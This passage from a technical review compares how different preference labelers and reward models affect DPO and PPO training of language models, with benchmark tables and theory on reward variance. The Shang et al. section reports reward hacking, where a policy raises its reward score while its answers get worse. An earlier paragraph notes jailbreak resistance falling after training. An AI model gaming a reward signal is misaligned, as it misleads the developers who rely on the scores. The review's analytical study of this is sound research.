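| HumanEval+ (programming) | 79.8 | 81.7 | 80.8 |

The averages differ by 0.5 points, while either set of labels raised the average by about 6. When Geng and colleagues kept the size rule but replaced DPO with SimPO, the average fell by 1.0. The two policies differ more on some benchmarks, with GPT-4o's labels raising TruthfulQA by 4.7 points more than the size rule did, and MATH by 2.0 points less.

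AlpacaEval 2 is the largest exception. The size rule raised the policy's score on this benchmark from 12.2 to 36.1, and GPT-4o's labels did much worse. The published averages imply a score of roughly 27 with GPT-4o's labels, if the scores on GSM8K and two reasoning benchmarks barely changed. The difference of about 9 points would be as large as the one in the SimPO paper, and would favour the cruder labeler.

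Geng and colleagues attribute the drop to a preference for longer answers in GPT-4o's labels. The policy trained on those labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. The size rule has no such bias. Its chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and its rejected ones 777, perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeats itself until it hits the length limit. Length may not explain the whole drop, though, because the correction should cancel the benefit of writing more without pushing a long-winded policy far below an equally good concise one. Comparing the uncorrected win rates would show how much of the drop is due to length.

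The rule can work without using the text of the answers because it relies on which model wrote each one, information that GPT-4o doesn't have. Model size predicts quality well on most tasks, but where it doesn't, the rule can train the policy in the wrong direction. For example, Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with an average resistance score of 57.6 against 71.1. After training on pairs that always favoured the larger model, the policy's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the official Tülu 3 data also lowered it, but only to 79.1.

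### The quality gap

Geng and colleagues explain their results with the delta learning hypothesis, their proposal that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if both are worse than what it already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on the better answer would hurt, or at best not help, because the policy would imitate an answer worse than its own. Preference training can still help because it moves the policy in the direction from the worse answer to the better one, and the policy can continue past the better one.

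The first test used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 of them on average. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When the pairs were reversed, the model wrote 1.1 headings on average. When both answers had three headings, it wrote 6.1, close to the original 5.9.

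The effect is much smaller for general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 63.9 to 64.3 on the average of eight benchmarks after training to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2. On this account, labels matter mainly through their overall direction.

Geng and colleagues measured how large the gap has to be by building 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on the 1-to-5 scale from Tülu 3. A dataset's quality gap is the difference between its two models' average ratings. The trained policy's score rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The official Tülu 3 data fit the same pattern, although a judge had selected those pairs.

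A gap between the chosen and rejected answers isn't enough by itself. The policy improved less than expected when the chosen answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than the policy. The policy got worse when the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. In those two runs, training lowered the probability of both answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when even the rejected answer is much better than what the policy writes, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

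They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model. Each model is a vector $\theta$ that gives an input the label 1 or 0 depending on which side of a plane it falls. A true vector $\theta^*$ gives the correct labels, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its own vector and $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of that angle, so a better model has a higher $\alpha$. Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label random inputs, and a student learns to prefer the first teacher's labels to the second's. The average training step moves the student in the direction

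$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however bad both are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. With a suitable learning rate and number of steps, the student very probably improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_v \rangle,$$

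where $\alpha_0$ is the student's own cosine, and $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's normalized vector and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The right-hand side is large only if the teachers' errors point the same way as the student's. In a space with many dimensions this rarely happens, because two random directions are almost perpendicular.

The first teacher is often wrong where the second is right, so many pairs are mislabeled, but the student still improves because the labels are right on average. This may explain why two labelers that disagree on a fifth of the pairs can train similar policies. In the first step of DPO, every pair has the same weight, so reversing a random 20% of otherwise consistent pairs cancels another 20% and leaves 60% of the original update. Random mistakes slow learning without changing its direction, whereas systematic mistakes, such as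 favoring longer responses, do change it. The proof uses a simplified loss and no language model, so it only illustrates the mechanism.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the open model's developers tried to improve an older preference dataset by using better models to write the answers, and gained nothing. GPT-judged pairs helped only after the developers increased the contrast between the two answers. These pairs and pairs from the size rule improved different benchmarks, so the developers used both. That difference complicates the claim that labelers are interchangeable, although the two sets differ in their answers as well as their labels.

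*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's size-rule pairs for DPO on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The training lowered the model's accuracy, though the same recipe caused no such problem in an ordinary model. DPO worked after the developers switched off two mechanisms that spread the work evenly among the parts. A bad result after preference training therefore doesn't always mean that the labels were bad.

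### Better labelers, similar policies

If the quality gap levels off, a more accurate labeler should add little once a less accurate one has reached the plateau. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tests this with three labelers, GPT-4o, RRM-7B and RRM-32B. The two RRMs write out their reasoning before they pick the better of two answers. All three labeled the same answers to 80,000 Tülu queries, and Qwen2.5-7B was trained with DPO on each set of labels.

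| Labeler | Arena-Hard | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.3 | 16.7 to 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9 | 48.9 to 54.8 |
| RRM-7B | 53.8 | 52.1 to 55.7 |
| RRM-32B | 55.4 | 52.8 to 58.1 |

The intervals for the three trained policies all overlap. The largest difference between their scores is 3.5 points, slightly less than the roughly 3.9 needed to statistically distinguish two independent scores with these intervals. The intervals also exclude variation between training runs. Even the labels that led to the lowest score produced a gain of 33.6 points, about 90% of the largest gain.

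The labelers themselves differ much more. When picking the best of 32 answers to questions with known solutions, GPT-4o was right 56.0% of the time, RRM-7B 66.8% and RRM-32B 77.4%. On competition mathematics, the figures were 56.9%, 82.0% and 89.8%. Very little of this advantage showed up in the policy's Arena-Hard score, although a mathematics benchmark might have shown more.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, scored 51.3 on Arena-Hard in the checklist paper before further training. All three trained policies ended up close to that score, though the two papers may have run the benchmark differently. Much of the 33-point gain may therefore come from learning to answer like an assistant, which almost any sensible labels could teach. A model that already has this skill would be a harder test of the labelers.

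The three labelers aren't independent, either. The RRM models learned partly from GPT-4o's preferences, through the Tülu 3 data and another 80,000 pairs that GPT-4o labeled. These two sources made up two sevenths of RRM-7B's training mix and a quarter of RRM-32B's, so we should expect some similarity between the resulting policies.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, using labelers they trained themselves. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Unlike DPO, PPO uses the reward model's scores and not just their order, so the reward model's quality could matter more.

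Ivison and colleagues compared reward models of two sizes, trained either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets. The "best of 16" column shows how well each reward model did without training the policy. The starting model wrote 16 answers, the reward model picked one, and the researchers graded that answer on the benchmarks that require longer answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO |
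|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

The starting model averaged 56.8, so PPO added 4.8 to 6.0 points whichever reward model it used. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. The lowest-scoring reward model, at 61.0 on a test where guessing gives about 50, produced the second-best policy.

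The individual benchmarks again moved more than the average, by 7.0 points on GSM8K and 5.9 on AlpacaEval 2. A developer who cares mainly about mathematics has good reason to choose the 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback. The larger reward models were even more useful when the training prompts came from GSM8K's own training set. The best policy's score then rose from 46% to 62%. Smaller reward models performed poorly on prompts unlike those they were trained on, so a labeler can be good enough for general chat but too weak for a particular subject.

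Ivison and colleagues rank the quality of the preference data first in importance, then the algorithm, then the reward model. Their "data" includes the labels as well as the prompts and answers, so the ranking doesn't show that labels are unimportant. One of their comparisons isolates the labels by using UltraFeedback, which has both an overall score from GPT-4 for every answer and separate scores for qualities such as honesty. DPO reached an average of 60.3 with pairs based on the overall score and 61.0 with pairs based on the mean of the separate scores. The 0.7-point difference equals the range across Tülu 3's five judges.

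### Replacing one judge with another

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, studied how to build preference data with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, then repeated their experiments with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They sampled answers from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and a pool of other open models, had the judge score them from 0 to 9, and trained the Tülu model with DPO. They used six prompts with each judge, from a bare request for a score to a comparison with detailed questions about both answers.

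| Prompt for the judge | Average, Llama | Average, Qwen | Arena-Hard, Llama | Arena-Hard, Qwen | LiveBench, Llama | LiveBench, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score one answer | 43.5 | 43.4 | 33.8 | 37.2 | 26.4 | 26.5 |
| Score a pair | 41.5 | 41.3 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 24.8 | 21.8 |
| Pair, with guidelines | 41.3 | 41.8 | 31.8 | 36.6 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| Pair, with explanation | 41.8 | 41.9 | 32.7 | 35.4 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
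| Pair, with both | 41.2 | 41.0 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 22.9 | 20.7 |
| Pair, with both and detailed questions | 40.3 | 40.8 | 29.6 | 32.8 | 23.8 | 23.3 |

The published Qwen average for the fifth prompt is 40.04, but this appears to be an error, since the five scores it is based on average 41.04.

With the same prompt, the two judges' averages never differed by more than 0.5 points, while the starting model's average was 34.0. Prompt choice mattered more. Each judge's average varied by about 3 points across prompts, and the simplest prompt was best for both. As with the checklist method, how a developer questions a judge can have a larger effect than which judge it is. But detailed questions helped in the checklist paper, whereas He and colleagues found that they hurt.

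The averages are similar because differences on individual benchmarks largely cancel. Qwen's labels gave a higher Arena-Hard score with all six prompts, by 1.2 to 4.8 points, but a lower score with five of the six on LiveBench, which checks answers against known solutions. Which labeler looks better therefore usually depends on which of the two benchmarks a developer uses.

He and colleagues also compared a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, with a judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Skywork scored 94.3 on RewardBench, the highest result at the time, and Llama scored 84.0. The RewardBench ranking again failed to predict the ranking of the policies. The policy trained on Llama's labels scored higher on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average.

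The most direct test of whether popular reward models and judges are interchangeable would be to label the same Tülu-style pairs with a Skywork model, ArmoRM and GPT-4o. No published experiment appears to have done this. The comparison by He and colleagues comes closest, but it leaves out ArmoRM and GPT-4o. The checklist paper compared Skywork with ArmoRM, but on answers from a single Qwen model and without GPT-4o.

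### Strong labelers and easy comparisons

One objection is that most of these tests compare strong labelers with one another. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 Turbo are all large general models, so it's not surprising that they give similar labels. The much smaller PairRM did clearly worse than ArmoRM.

Still, some quite weak labelers have done well. The size rule doesn't use the answers at all, and Ivison and colleagues' weakest reward model did little better than guessing on RewardBench. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a weak language model on human preferences, had it label further pairs, and used those labels to train the policy. According to the summary in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), these labels at times matched or surpassed human ones, even when the policy was a stronger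 model than the labeler.

This view therefore depends on what "competent" means. If it only means that a labeler trains good policies, the claim is true by definition. The view needs a standard that developers can apply before training, and RewardBench is a poor candidate because it badly predicted the results of Ivison and colleagues and of He and colleagues.

A more serious problem is that the answers differ enough in quality that a labeler can rank them correctly most of the time without fine judgment. UltraFeedback's original answers come from models as different as GPT-4 and early open models such as Falcon, and Tülu 3's also come from a varied pool. The size rule creates a difference in strength on purpose.

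A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that the two answers in each pair differ in quality by $D$ points and that the labeler picks the better one with probability $p$. The average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers is then

$$pD - (1-p)D = (2p - 1)D.$$

| Difference between the answers, $D$ | Gap with $p = 0.7$ | Gap with $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

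When the answers are far apart, both labelers produce gaps above 0.55 points, where Geng and colleagues' results levelled off, so using the better labeler makes little difference. When the answers are close, both gaps are below 0.55 points, where widening the gap still improves the policy. The calculation assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair. Real labelers make more of their mistakes on close pairs, where a mistake narrows the gap less, so the true gaps would be somewhat wider.

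The plateau is also less certain than it would appear from a single number. In experiments by He and colleagues, who sorted pairs by the difference between the judge's two scores, differences of 2 or 3 on a ten-point scale worked best. Policies trained on those pairs averaged 1.3 points more than policies trained on pairs with a difference of 1, and 5.4 points more than those trained on differences of 4 or more, so very wide gaps can evidently do harm. Pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or more also beat pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by 9.4 points. This seems to contradict the idea that absolute quality matters little, but the policy's own answers averaged 6.7, so the low-scoring chosen answers were worse than what the policy typically wrote. Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains in that case.

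Ivison and colleagues' PPO experiment is the best reply to the objection about the answers, because the policy generated all of them. The average after training still varied by only 1.2 points across four reward models. However, the same reward models differed by 4.2 points when choosing among 16 answers from one model, so they were not equally good at that task. DPO is closer to this second test when each training pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of several answers from one model. Meng and colleagues built their pairs this way, and the choice of labeler made a much larger difference.

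## The case that the best labeler depends on the model being trained

These conflicting results would be easier to explain if no labeler were best for every policy. A reward model might score one policy's good answers well above its bad ones but give nearly equal scores to everything another policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen, and that an accurate reward model can then be worse for training than an inaccurate one.

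The proof covers policy-gradient training, a kind of reinforcement learning that includes PPO. Each update makes the answers with above-average scores more probable. If all the scores are nearly equal, no answer is far above average, so the policy hardly changes.

### Reward variance

For a policy $\pi$ and a prompt $x$, the *reward variance* of a reward model $r$ is the variance of the scores it gives to the policy's own answers:

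$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance. Since the answers come from the policy, the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

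The main theorem concerns $t_\gamma$, the training time until the policy's average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$. It holds for the reward used in training and also for the *ground truth*, the ideal reward that developers care about but can't measure directly:

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{1/3}}.$$

The variance is averaged over the training prompts and measured before training starts. $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the maximum answer length, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the minimum training time by 10. The theorem guarantees slow training when the variance is low, but training with high variance can still be slow or move the model in the wrong direction.

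Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but doesn't solve the problem, because training algorithms estimate each update from a few sampled answers, and larger scores also amplify the noise in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results.

A small example shows how the best reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A and B are good, with a true reward of 1, and C is poor, with a true reward of 0. Policy 1 writes A 30% of the time, B 1% and C 69%. Policy 2 writes A 1% of the time, B 30% and C 69%. Reward model 1 gives A a score of 1, B 0.1 and C 0, and reward model 2 gives A 0.1, B 1 and C 0. Both reward models score both good answers above the poor one, so they are equally accurate.

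| | Reward variance | Initial rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, reward model 1 | 0.210 | 0.088 |
| Policy 1, reward model 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Policy 2, reward model 1 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Policy 2, reward model 2 | 0.210 | 0.088 |

The last column shows how fast the average true reward starts to rise, assuming that each answer has its own adjustable parameter. Each policy improves about nine times faster with its matching reward model. Reward model 2's high score for B barely helps policy 1, which almost never writes B. Razin and colleagues prove that the gap can be even larger for policies of this simple kind. Training time can be arbitrarily long with the wrong reward model, but it stays below a fixed limit with the right one.

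### Does variance predict improvement?

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the ground truth, so a policy counted as improved if ArmoRM gave its answers higher scores. The policy was a supervised fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself, with its scores for half the prompts divided by 1,000. This kept its accuracy perfect but lowered its variance to 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. They then trained the policy on each reward model's scores using RLOO, which takes less compute than PPO.

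The policy improved much more slowly with the sixth reward model than with less accurate ones. This was expected, because dividing the scores by 1,000 removed nearly all the training signal from half the prompts. More surprisingly, the policy's ArmoRM score rose faster early in training with one of the less accurate reward models than with the unmodified ArmoRM, whose variance was only 0.256. In longer runs with the less accurate models, the score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance can therefore speed up early progress without leading to a better final policy, but early progress still matters because developers usually stop after a few epochs.

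The next table shows how strongly each property of the reward models correlated with the policy's improvement after one epoch. "Both" is the average of variance and accuracy.

| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

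Each correlation is based on only six reward models, so it needs to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Variance alone reaches that level only in the first experiment. The weak correlations for accuracy result partly from the design, since one of the six reward models combines perfect accuracy with very slow training. The combined measure did best in all four experiments, which fits the theory that variance helps only if the reward model ranks the answers correctly.

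### Four public reward models, six policies

Razin and colleagues then trained six policies with four publicly available reward models. The table gives the rise in ArmoRM's score, with each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets. Policies marked "SFT" had received only supervised fine-tuning, while the "Instruct" models had already been through their developer's full training.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma-2B (88.4) | Tülu 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
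|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

GRM-Llama-3B was the best labeler for four of the six policies, and the other two each had a different winner. A developer who always used GRM-Llama-3B would have lost a moderate share of the best available gain, 16% on Pythia-1B and 13% on Llama-3.2-1B SFT. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the four results are too close to tell apart.

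One of the two exceptions also depended on the algorithm. When Razin and colleagues repeated the three 1-billion-parameter experiments with GRPO, another policy-gradient method, the Tülu reward model no longer led on Llama-3.2-1B SFT, where the differences among all four results were within the noise. GRM-Gemma-2B still led on Pythia-1B.

Reward variance doesn't explain these exceptions well. GRM-Gemma-2B had the lowest variance of the four for every policy, yet it was the best choice for Pythia-1B. For Pythia-2.8B, the Tülu reward model had slightly higher variance and accuracy than GRM-Llama-3B, but the policy improved less with it. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and was the worst choice for four of the six, probably because it was also the least accurate. The experiment supports the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy, but it doesn't support the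 theorem's explanation for this.

### When a wrong score helps

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up that shares several authors with the earlier paper, examine which of a reward model's mistakes affect training. In their simplest setting, each answer $y$ has its own parameter, which rises or falls at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

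where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An answer therefore gains ground quickly if it is already common and scores above average. This leads to three categories of error:

- Benign errors hardly affect training. The reward model may give a wrong score to an answer that the policy almost never writes, or to one that scores below average anyway and so loses probability.
- Beneficial errors speed training up. An example is too low a score for a mediocre answer that the policy writes often.
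- Harmful errors include scoring a bad answer above the best one, which leads to *reward hacking*, where the policy's score rises while its answers get worse. A middling score for a common bad answer can also do harm, because the policy may get stuck on it.

Beneficial errors are the least intuitive kind. In one simulation, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. The policy starts by writing the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and the bad ones 45% in total, for an average reward of 0. The best answer's parameter rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, but the mediocre answer's rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. Soon the policy writes almost nothing but the mediocre answer, so its answers differ too little in reward for it to learn much more.

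Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average reward drops to −0.9, so the best answer's parameter rises at a rate of 0.095 and the mediocre answer's falls at a rate of 0.05. The policy moves directly to the best answer.

Picking the scores with the higher reward variance before training would have been the wrong choice here. The initial variance is 0.82 with the correct scores and 0.19 with the mistaken ones. Shang and colleagues point out that training with the correct scores is slow because the variance collapses later, once the policy has settled on the mediocre answer.

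They found a similar effect with simple rules as labelers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb and using words in alphabetical order. When one constraint was much easier for the model, a rule that gave partial credit could lead it to learn only that one. A rule that rewarded only fully correct answers taught it both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest. When the constraints were about equally hard for the model, both rules tended to work.

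### Thirteen reward models, four policies

In a larger comparison, Shang and colleagues trained four policies on UltraFeedback prompts with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the ground truth. They proposed a *harm-aware accuracy*, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected answer still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test, was a much worse predictor.

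The clearest evidence that the policy matters comes from the reward model InternLM2-1.8B. The comparison below with GRM-Llama-3B shows how much ArmoRM's score rose and how often a GPT judge chose the trained policy's answer over the starting policy's.

| Policy | InternLM2, ArmoRM score | InternLM2, win rate | GRM-Llama-3B, ArmoRM score | GRM-Llama-3B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.28 | 62.8% | +0.22 | 61.6% |
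| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.22 | 70.4% | +0.37 | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 | 0.9% | +0.46 | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | 19.1% | +2.26 | 95.7% |

By ArmoRM's scores, InternLM2 was the best of the 13 reward models for OLMo, but it ruined Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which looks like reward hacking. We could not have predicted this from its accuracy, since InternLM2 ranked 82.8% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly, almost the same as an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. Those pairs contain other models' answers, so accuracy on them doesn't show how a reward model will score the unusual answers that a policy may drift towards during training.

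The failure doesn't depend on using ArmoRM as the grader. Shang and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model as the ground truth, and InternLM2 again lowered the score sharply, by 1.77. The ranking of the other reward models did depend on the grader. The 13 reward models included five other Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which ranked fifth to ninth when ArmoRM was the ground truth but first to fifth when the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was. The differences within the top group are small compared with the variation between runs, but the pattern suggests that part of a labeler's apparent advantage comes from its similarity to the grader.

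For policies other than InternLM2, there is less reason to choose a different reward model for each. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B had the highest win rate under the GPT judge for two policies and was within about 4 points of the highest for the other two. With 500 comparisons per policy, each win rate has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so a developer could have used RM-Mistral-7B for every policy and lost little. The experiment is better evidence that a labeler can fail badly on a particular policy than that every policy needs its own labeler.

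### What carries over to DPO

All of these results concern training that uses the scores themselves, whereas DPO uses only the labels. In the three-answer example, both reward models would give DPO the same training pairs, except where it compares A with B, and the version of ArmoRM with shrunken scores would produce the same pairs as the original. Low reward variance doesn't harm DPO, at least as long as the scores stay distinct. Razin and colleagues prove a related result, that perfect accuracy is always optimal when a reward model picks the best of several answers without any training. They leave DPO and similar methods to future work.

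The policy can still matter for DPO because a labeler may be more accurate on some models' answers than on others'. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's answers ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. The one trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. It would therefore be the better labeler for the policy's answers, despite being less accurate on UltraFeedback. The four public reward models differed less in this way, and RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate for all six policies.

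Scores can also affect DPO if developers use them to filter the pairs. In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. They kept every pair for which $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, the reward model's confidence that the first answer is better, exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 requires a score difference of at least 1.73, so a reward model with more widely spread scores produces more training pairs.

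The two reward models compared were built on the same 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The broad one was trained on a mixture of preference datasets, and the narrow one only on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between long answers to questions. From the same 12,193 prompts, the broad model produced 33,755 pairs at the 0.85 threshold and the narrow one produced 11,458. The table gives win rates on 300 questions from the original AlpacaEval, whose baseline is older and weaker than AlpacaEval 2's. Rejection sampling is supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answer.

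| Method | Narrow reward model | Broad reward model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.17 | 69.83 | +4.66 |
| Rejection sampling | 68.17 | 71.00 | +2.83 |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.90 | 68.90 | 71.91 | +3.01 |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 72.33 | 74.92 | +2.59 |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.80 | 72.91 | 67.56 | −5.35 |

Khaki and colleagues conclude that PPO is more sensitive to the reward model than RS-DPO is. That would fit the theory, since PPO uses the scores at every step, but the evidence is weak. Each win rate has a standard error of 2.5 to 2.75 points, so the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3.7 points, and none of the changes in the table is clearly larger than chance. The largest change is also in RS-DPO rather than PPO, at the 0.80 threshold, where the broad reward model did worse. Khaki and colleagues attribute this to the large number of pairs, 70,510, many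 of them with small quality differences. If so, the right threshold depends on the reward model, and using the same threshold for both reward models can make the better labeler look worse. The experiment also used only one policy, so it can't show whether different policies need different labelers.

### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, adapt the idea of reward variance to DPO. A prompt's *preference variance* is

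$$\mathrm{PVar}[x] = \mathrm{Var}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

Preference variance is zero if all the answers to a prompt have the same score, and approaches its maximum of 0.25 if nearly every pair has a clear winner. Guo and colleagues estimate it by sampling answers from the starting policy and scoring them with a fixed reward model. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" gets similar answers, so its preference variance is low. A request for help with hacking may get both refusals and instructions, so its preference variance is high.

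They also present a theorem that the size of DPO's gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times $\mathrm{PVar}[x]^{1/3}$, where $r$ is now the policy's implicit reward $\hat r$. As stated, this can't hold at the start of training. The policy and its frozen copy are identical then, so $\hat r$ and the preference variance are both zero, and the theorem implies that the gradient is zero too. But DPO initially gives every labeled pair a weight of one half, and the gradient is generally not zero. A second theorem uses the external reward model's scores instead and adds an error term. At the start of training, that term is at least twice the largest score in absolute value, which for most reward models is far more than 0.25, so developers can learn little from the bound about which prompts to choose.

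The experiments don't depend on the theorems. Training with DPO on prompts with high preference variance gave better results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard than training on random prompts or those with low variance. Guo and colleagues report that choosing prompts by preference variance also worked better than choosing them by the gap between the answers' scores, whether the reward model had 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. They also found that training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance, using the dataset's original labels, produced a better policy than training on the full dataset. They describe those labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them.

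These results suggest that even a small reward model can identify useful prompts, and that which prompts are useful depends on the policy, since a policy learns little from a prompt it always answers the same way. They don't show that different policies need different labelers. To test that for DPO, researchers would have to combine several labelers with several policies, as Shang and colleagues did for reinforcement learning.

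## How often labelers disagree about the same answers

In DPO, replacing the labeler changes the training data only where the old and new labelers choose different answers. The *agreement rate* is the share of answer pairs on which two labelers choose the same answer, and therefore the share of the data that a swap leaves unchanged. Published rates range from below 50% to above 95%, but much of that range comes from differences in the task. To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know how similar the answers were, how the researchers treated ties, and how often the labelers would agree by chance.

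Chance gives 50% when each labeler has to pick one of two answers and picks either equally often. It gives a third when a tie is also allowed and all three verdicts are equally common, and more when one verdict dominates. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It can be low even when raw agreement is high. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which counts a tie as a third verdict, gives the example of a comparison in which one model wins most of the time, so that two judges would often agree without reading anything.

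### A reward model against existing labels

In the largest comparison, *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scored both answers in every pair of five public preference datasets with the reward model FsfairX. FsfairX is built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback and the 272,898 pairs of the Tülu 3 mixture, it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was higher on the fifth dataset, which has only programming questions and whose rejected answers contain deliberately inserted bugs.

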